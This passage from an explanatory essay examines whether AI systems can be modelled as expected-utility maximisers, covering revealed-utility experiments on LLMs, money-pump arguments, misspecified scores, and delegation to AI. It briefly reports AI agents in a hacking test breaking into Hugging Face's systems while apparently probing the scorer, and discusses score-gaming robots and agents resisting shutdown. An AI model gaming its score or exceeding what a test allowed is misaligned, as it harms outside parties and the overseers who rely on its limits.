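Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same medical cases to test utilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, again supplying the three acts and the patient's two possible conditions. They took each model's stated probabilities and found the utilities of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its choices. They also asked each model what its utilities were. The table shows how often each set of utilities gave the choice the model had made.

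| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs when the prompt included the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched its choices less often than picking one of the three acts at random, which would match a third of them. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because they were fitted to those decisions. In some settings the models also deferred nearly every time, so a very low cost of deferral explains almost all of their choices there. Still, asking such a model for its utilities can't establish what they are.

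Telling the model which costs to use usually moved its fitted costs in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and some moved the wrong way. Telling it the true probability raised the apparent cost of deferring relative to that of a wrong diagnosis. A prompt meant to correct the model's beliefs therefore also changed its apparent values, whereas in a decision table one can change a probability without changing the utilities.

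A third experiment removed uncertainty about utilities by stating them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used six small open models and 20 datasets on matters such as college dropout. In one case, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so helping is better if the chance of dropping out is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The experimenters varied the costs and described them in eight ways, for example as insurance, a bet or a sure payment.

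When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just stated. That probability also changed when the payoffs were given, although the evidence was the same. After training on worked calculations, three of the six models contradicted their stated probability in fewer than 2% of choices when the wording was of a kind they had practised. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing payoffs. Models trained to answer without showing a calculation still got 16–43% of choices wrong when training had left out a whole type of description. People's choices can also change with the description, as the lung-cancer patients' did.

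Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model notices that its problem is incomplete. They removed one or both costs, replaced them with irrelevant text of the same length, and asked the model to name what was missing. Untrained models answering directly were right in 11–43% of cases, and trained ones in 85–99.7%. This ability would be useful in an adviser that might otherwise invent the missing number. But the models chose among four answers: one cost missing, the other missing, both, or neither. A model that can spot an empty cell in a known table may still fail to notice a missing row, such as the cook's bacteria.

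### When the model has to draw up the table

DeLLMa is an early attempt to give a language model that wider task. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model lists hidden factors that could affect a decision, forecasts the values they might take, and constructs a utility function. The method then selects the best act. This covers most of the work of specification, but it happens in one go. DeLLMa doesn't use feedback from the environment, so Deng and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks with many steps.

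Deng and colleagues' own method, PlanU, fills in more of the table by trial. It builds a tree of acts and the states they lead to, adding new states as it reaches them. The environment supplies the rewards. For each act, PlanU records a range of possible returns, not just an average, and it favours acts that lead to unfamiliar states. They report that it outperforms earlier methods in several environments where acts sometimes fail.

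PlanU can therefore discover states that nobody listed for it, which neither the support controller nor the medical tests required. But it needs an environment where it can try many acts and observe the results. A simulated kitchen allows this, whereas the villagers can dig their well only once. PlanU is also given the rewards, so it doesn't have to work out what should count as a good result.

AI systems already do some specification with human help. A coding agent wrote the support controller's rules, templates and solver under Vatsa and Eiers's direction. The first controller, with Qwen as its language model, failed on 20 of 114 tasks. After two rounds of corrections, failures fell to 12 and then 5 on new sets of tasks. Most of the remaining mistakes were in reading conversations and carrying out steps. Vatsa and Eiers haven't yet tested whether a coding agent could build such a controller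 without their direction.

The same benchmark could test this ability. Experimenters would withhold the troubleshooting guide and ask a model to list the possible faults and checks. They could then build one controller from the model's list and another from the guide's, and compare how many tasks each solved. As in the experiment with the car that won't start, they would know what was missing from the list.

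### What a capable agent must have learned

If a system can learn to act well without a table, perhaps nobody needs to write one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must still have learned a predictive model, whether or not its designers gave it one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model.

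*World model* has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In the theorem it means an approximation of the probability P of reaching each next state from each state with each act. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
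- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its acts can then recover each probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses choices that resemble bets. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50. An observer who varies k will see the robot switch from blue to red at about 30, and can infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

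Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but it requires the agent's preferences to obey axioms, whereas Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is good at reaching goals. Since the observer sets the goal, it doesn't matter how much the agent enjoys an open door, and the distortion in Jones's bets on the convertible can't arise. But the observer needs to know the goal, because the robot's acts alone don't reveal both what it expects and what it is trying to do.

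The guarantee is much weaker for rare events than for common ones. If an agent handles goals with up to 201 subgoals and succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent, an observer can recover a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.053. For a probability of 0.001, the possible error is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and have almost no information about a 1 in 1,000 risk, although a risk of that size changed the best act in the omelette problem. The theorem's goals are also either met or not met, so it doesn't reflect how much worse an illness is than a spoiled omelette.

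Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals involve only the next state need not contain a recoverable model. Its choices show which act is more likely to reach the goal, but not the probability that either act will reach it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result, with weaker guarantees, to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. It also covers agents competent at a smaller range of goals. Both versions of the result start from a fixed list of states and acts, which the observer uses to describe the goals. They show that a competent agent has learned the probabilities for the listed states and acts, but they don't show how the agent, or anyone else, would find the right ones to list.

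### What training takes over from the designer

Learning can save people much of the work of estimating probabilities and writing rules. Vatsa and Eiers trained Qwen on Opus's successful conversations as an alternative to using their controller. Training raised the number of tasks Qwen solved from 31 to 100 out of 114, although nobody wrote down states or costs for it. Untrained Qwen with the controller solved 109 of the same tasks.

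Training also involves choices. Somebody had to decide that Opus was worth imitating, and keep the conversations that the benchmark's scorer counted as successes. These choices are harder to change later than the controller's. If the company decides that a customer's time matters more than the agent's, the controller needs a new cost and a new calculation, while the trained model needs new training. An engineer can read the controller's policy line by line to find out why it asks about travel before asking about the network, but can't read a model's weights that way.

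Some parts of a specification are easier to learn than others. Like the cook who chose by past cases, a cooking agent whose score falls whenever someone gets ill can learn to avoid contaminated eggs without knowing about bacteria. But if people fall ill the next day and the score counts only how much they enjoyed the omelette, the agent won't learn to avoid those eggs, however many breakfasts it makes. Its designers would first have to notice that the score leaves out illness.

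## What follows for expected-utility reasoning about advanced AI

People use expected utility theory in three ways when they think about advanced AI. A forecaster may try to predict what a future system will do by assuming that it will maximise expected utility. A designer may write a utility function for a system to maximise, like the cooking agent's score. And someone with a decision to make may ask whether handing it to a system has a higher expected utility than making it herself.

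Each job needs a different specification. The forecaster has to know which outcomes the system distinguishes and how much it values each one. The designer has to put human values into a form a machine can use, though the machine can learn many of the probabilities itself. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a person deciding whether to rely on a system has to consider how accurate its beliefs are, how far its values differ from hers, and which problems it will face. So a proof that advanced systems will maximise something would help the forecaster, but the designer would still have to work out what to specify.

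### The case for expecting a maximiser

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent must choose as if it maximised expected utility, or be open to avoidable losses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a fuller version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. It starts with a slice of mushroom pizza.

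1. It pays one cent to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. It accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion.
3. It accepts a free swap from onion to mushroom.

The agent now has the slice it started with and one cent less. If it would pay a cent for every swap, it would lose three cents each round and $30 over a thousand rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would protect the agent, and the argument doesn't favour any of the six possible rankings without ties.

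An agent can waste resources in this way even if no one exploits it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with less money. Apart from complications with options too large for his budget, he avoids such waste only if his choices are consistent with a single price for a life, whether or not he has ever thought of one.

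The gambles that Allais put to Savage lead to a similar loss. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether the agent gets the sure $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the sure $1 million.

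Before the toss, moving the switch turns a 50% chance of $1 million into a 45% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a cent to move it. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. Compared with never touching the switch, it has lost one cent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

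Developers want systems that don't waste money or time, so they have a reason to remove such habits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing. But if a machine's remaining mistakes are too subtle for people to notice, he thinks people may as well model it as consistent. Most players would treat a chess program this way if only a stronger program could find its errors. This works for chess because everyone knows the program's goal.

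### Which outcomes the observer allows

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is too weak to predict anything. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For the agent that goes round in circles with its pizza, an observer can give a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it makes those three swaps and loses a cent, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises its utility by losing the cent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

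How much this matters depends on what the observer counts as an outcome. Suppose she decides beforehand that only the topping matters, and watches the agent choose between every pair of ten toppings. With 45 pairs, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of choices. Only 3,628,800 of them, about 1 in 10 million, fit a ranking without ties, so she learns something about the agent if its choices fit one. But if she counts the same topping as a different outcome when the alternative on offer is different, as in Thoma's example, each of the 35 trillion sets fits some utility function.

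A defender of the coherence argument can reply that training restricts the outcomes. Developers reward systems for results, such as code that passes its tests, so a system that liked going in circles for its own sake would score badly, and training would tend to remove the habit. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) similarly argues that there is pressure towards consistently making certain outcomes more likely, even if coherence arguments don't guarantee such behavior.

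This is a good reply, but it depends on facts about training rather than a theorem about preferences. Shah accepts this in a comment on Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, and denies only that coherence theorems are among them. A forecaster who relies on facts about training also has to consider everything the developers reward. If they reward a system for asking permission before it deletes files, she can't describe its outcomes by the final state of the files alone.

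### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The argument depends on the claim that an agent is liable to avoidable losses unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley's own objection is that no theorem proves this. Savage's and Bolker's theorems are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky believes is the real argument for expected utility, is about strategies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

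The lung-cancer patient violated the completeness assumption when she could neither prefer one treatment nor call them equally good. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent has no preference between them, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If it starts with the egg and a dollar, trades both for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone, it has lost a dollar.

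The agent's preferences permit both trades but don't require either. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent avoids these money pumps without maximising expected utility.

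In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility as requirements of rationality. According to Thornley, his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Shah replied to Thornley with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between situations, and nobody can pump money from it. If it would pay to move from situation A to B, and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepts the theorem but says it rules out only cycles, which is far less than expected utility requires. Shah grants that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. They agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether leaving that assumption out of informal summaries was a serious mistake. For a forecaster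 it is serious, because she doesn't know whether a future system's preferences will be complete.

How the observer defines outcomes matters here too. If she records only what the agent holds, she may see it refuse to swap the album for the egg on one day and accept the same swap on another day when it hasn't previously given anything up. Fixed utilities allow this only if the egg and the album are exactly equal, but then an extra dollar should settle the choice, and it doesn't. If she also records what the agent has turned down, she can find a utility function that fits its behavior.

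### Whether avoiding losses is worth the effort

The philosopher Adam Bales asks whether advanced systems would make themselves immune to money pumps. Even if they did, they could be immune without maximising expected utility. Continuity, one of the standard axioms, requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome in return for a benefit. An agent that violates it might pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

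Bales also thinks immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Even a perfectly consistent agent can lose money to a fraudster who feeds it false information. Consistency also takes computing power that the agent could use for other things, such as understanding the stock market.

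He gives company boards as an example. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | X | Y | Z |
| Two | Y | Z | X |
| Three | Z | X | Y |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between firms, presumably because such cycles seldom cost the firms much or because voting has other advantages.

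The hospital administrator example weakens part of this case, since he can waste money without anyone exploiting him. But the point about computing is hard to answer, because Camara proves that an agent with limited time can sometimes serve its own objective better by violating the axioms. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid losses will push advanced systems towards expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, but he doesn't show how close they will get. That seems about right, so forecasters still need evidence about particular systems.

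### What a written objective leaves out

A system built to maximise a score has a goal by design, but the score covers only the outcomes its designer thought to include. Leaving an outcome out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the system will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in score.

Suppose a kitchen robot has ten minutes to divide between improving the flavour of breakfast and cleaning the kitchen. Its designers give it one point for each minute spent on flavour and forget about cleaning. But the diners value breakfast at the number of minutes spent on flavour multiplied by the number spent on cleaning.

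| Minutes on flavour | Minutes on cleaning | Robot's score | Worth to the diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A weak robot that moves only one minute raises its score by a fifth and the diners hardly notice, but a stronger robot that moves all five minutes makes the breakfast worthless. Designers who tested only the weak robot would have found little wrong with the score.

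The harm arises because flavour and cleaning compete for the same ten minutes. If a clean kitchen also raised the score, a stronger robot would clean more thoroughly. The robot has estimated its score correctly, so this isn't the optimiser's curse, and better estimates wouldn't help.

An incident in July 2026 may fit this pattern. During a test of hacking skill, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. If the score counted only success in the test, it gave no weight to the damage done to an outside company. But the score may not have been the cause, since the agents may also have misjudged what the test allowed.

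### A machine that is unsure of its objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that designers stop treating the written objective as complete. Under his proposal, the machine would aim at what people want, start out unsure what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence of it. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others that models the person and the machine as partners with a shared objective that the machine doesn't know at first.

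Uncertainty about whether a plan is good gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, its expected utility is 2. Asking her takes time worth 1, but she will stop the plan if it is bad, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would go ahead without asking.

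The advantage of asking depends on how well the owner answers. If she wrongly approves a bad plan or stops a good one 30% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is no better than acting at once. The robot therefore needs a model of her mistakes. If her answers depend on how it asks, it also needs a rule for deciding which answer to follow.

The designers also have to supply a range of possible objectives and say how likely each is. If none of those objectives includes avoiding illness, the robot will ignore illness just as one with a fixed score would, however many questions it asks about flavour. Russell's proposal is still an improvement, because the owner can correct a mistake about any objective within the range, whereas with a fixed score her objections have no effect unless someone rewrites the score.

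### Deciding how far to rely on a system

A person can sensibly rely on a system with an imperfect objective, just as people rely on financial advisers who charge fees. Herrmann and colleagues analyse this as Alice's choice between making a decision herself and delegating it to Bob, who may be an AI system. They find that delegating every decision is much harder to justify than delegating decisions of one kind.

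Suppose Bob shares Alice's values and faces the same problems. By an earlier theorem that Herrmann and colleagues cite, Alice should be willing to delegate every possible decision to him only if she totally trusts his estimates. This means that if she learned that Bob expected a payoff of at least 5, she would expect at least 5 too, and the same would hold for every other quantity and threshold.

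Herrmann and colleagues prove that if Bob's values may differ from hers, she also needs near-perfect agreement with him. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what Bob believes and values, he must prefer it too. This requirement is so strict partly because the theorem, like Savage's, covers a very rich set of acts.

Alice needs much less agreement with Bob if she is delegating a single kind of decision. In one example, she gives rain a 50% chance and will be offered one bet, which costs 0.45 and pays 1 if it rains. Bob will say the chance of rain is either 60% or 40%. Alice thinks he is far too cautious, and is sure that it will rain if he says 60% and that it won't if he says 40%. Bob buys the bet only if he says 60%, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 to her. If she decided alone, she would buy it anyway and expect to gain 0.05.

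Delegating never leaves Alice worse off here, whatever the price, but she and Bob still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, Bob refuses the bet even when he says 60%, while Alice would want to buy it if she heard him say that.

Bob may also have access to opportunities that Alice lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, the two have the same beliefs and values. Alice can meet three gambles, with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She refuses the last one, so if each is equally likely, she expects 0.67 on average. Bob can meet the same three plus two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so he expects 1.9. Alice should delegate as long as Bob's fee is less than the difference of 1.23.

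Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also counts missed winnings as losses, even when refusing the gamble was the right choice. Measured this way, the difference is 1.46, so a fee of 1.3 would look worthwhile even though paying it would leave Alice slightly poorer on average. Her own utilities are a safer guide than the score when she and Bob face different gambles.

Reach can also be a reason not to delegate. If Bob could face a sixth, equally likely situation in which every option loses at least 10, his average would fall below zero. Alice would then do better to make the decision herself, even though Bob shares her values and chooses as well as she does.

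These results assume that Alice and Bob both maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks. They defend it as a benchmark, arguing that if delegating everything to an agent with transparent, rational reasoning is hard to justify, delegating everything to an opaque one must be harder. This argument supports their warning against delegating everything better than it supports any particular case of limited delegation. When a model's choices contradict its stated probabilities, Alice can't judge it by the accuracy of those probabilities. She has to test its choices directly, which works for small, repeated decisions but is dangerous when a single mistake could be disastrous.

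She also needs to know which problems the system will face. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that attempts to match people's trust to a system's accuracy presuppose a small world with known goals and options. They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy weather who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees, and in a storm the hiker slips on wet ground and injures her head. Knowing that the tool was always right about distances wouldn't have helped the hiker decide whether to ask about distance, look for shelter or turn back.

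That is a fair criticism of tests that measure only whether a recommendation was correct. However, someone could compare injuries among hikers who used the tool and similar hikers who didn't. The comparison would reflect some dangers that nobody had listed, as long as they caused injuries that someone recorded.

### Whether an inexact agent is safer

An agent that can't list every outcome or calculate every probability isn't necessarily safer than one that can. It may well not be an expected-utility maximiser by the strict definition, but the warnings about maximisers can still apply to it. The kitchen robot could follow a crude rule of moving time from cleaning to flavour, a minute at a time, as long as the score rises. It would end up with a filthy kitchen without ever calculating an expected utility. An agent whose model leaves out a 1 in 1,000 risk of illness can also do harm that an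 exact agent with the same values would have avoided.

Some departures from the expected-utility ideal might make a system safer. Suppose an agent has no preference between finishing a task and being switched off, and making the task slightly more rewarding doesn't change this. It would have less reason to resist being switched off than an agent that preferred to finish. Lacking a preference between options unrelated to being switched off wouldn't have this effect.

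Researchers could test the general claim by comparing how often systems with more and less consistent choices cause damage in simulated work. The systems would need to have similar ability, because a system that fails at most tasks will also fail at many harmful ones. If the less consistent systems caused just as much damage, inexactness would offer no protection.

### Whether capability makes the ideal model accurate

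Other people expect the gap between real agents and the ideal to close as systems improve. More capable systems make fewer mistakes on a given problem, and they may notice when their choices form a cycle. But they also have more options to compare and can distinguish outcomes more finely, so they have more preferences to keep consistent. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. In the medical tests described earlier, extra reasoning made GPT-5's choices fit a utility function better in one setting and worse in another.

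Even a perfectly consistent system could be hard to predict. A beginner watching a chess champion can't guess the next move, but she can predict that the champion will win, because she knows what counts as winning. If the champion had secretly decided to lose, the beginner's confidence in the champion's skill would lead her to predict the wrong result. A forecaster who knows that a system is capable but doesn't know what it values could make the same mistake.

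To test whether the ideal model is becoming more accurate, researchers could fit utilities to half of a system's choices, use them to predict the other half, and repeat this with more capable systems. They would have to fix the list of outcomes before seeing the choices. They should also compare the predictions with those of a simpler rule, such as that the system will do whatever its training rewarded most often in similar cases. If expected utility's advantage over the simpler rule on unfamiliar problems grew with capability, that would be good evidence for the inference. An advantage only on problems like those in training would be much weaker evidence, since a system can learn to be consistent on the kinds of cases it was trained on.
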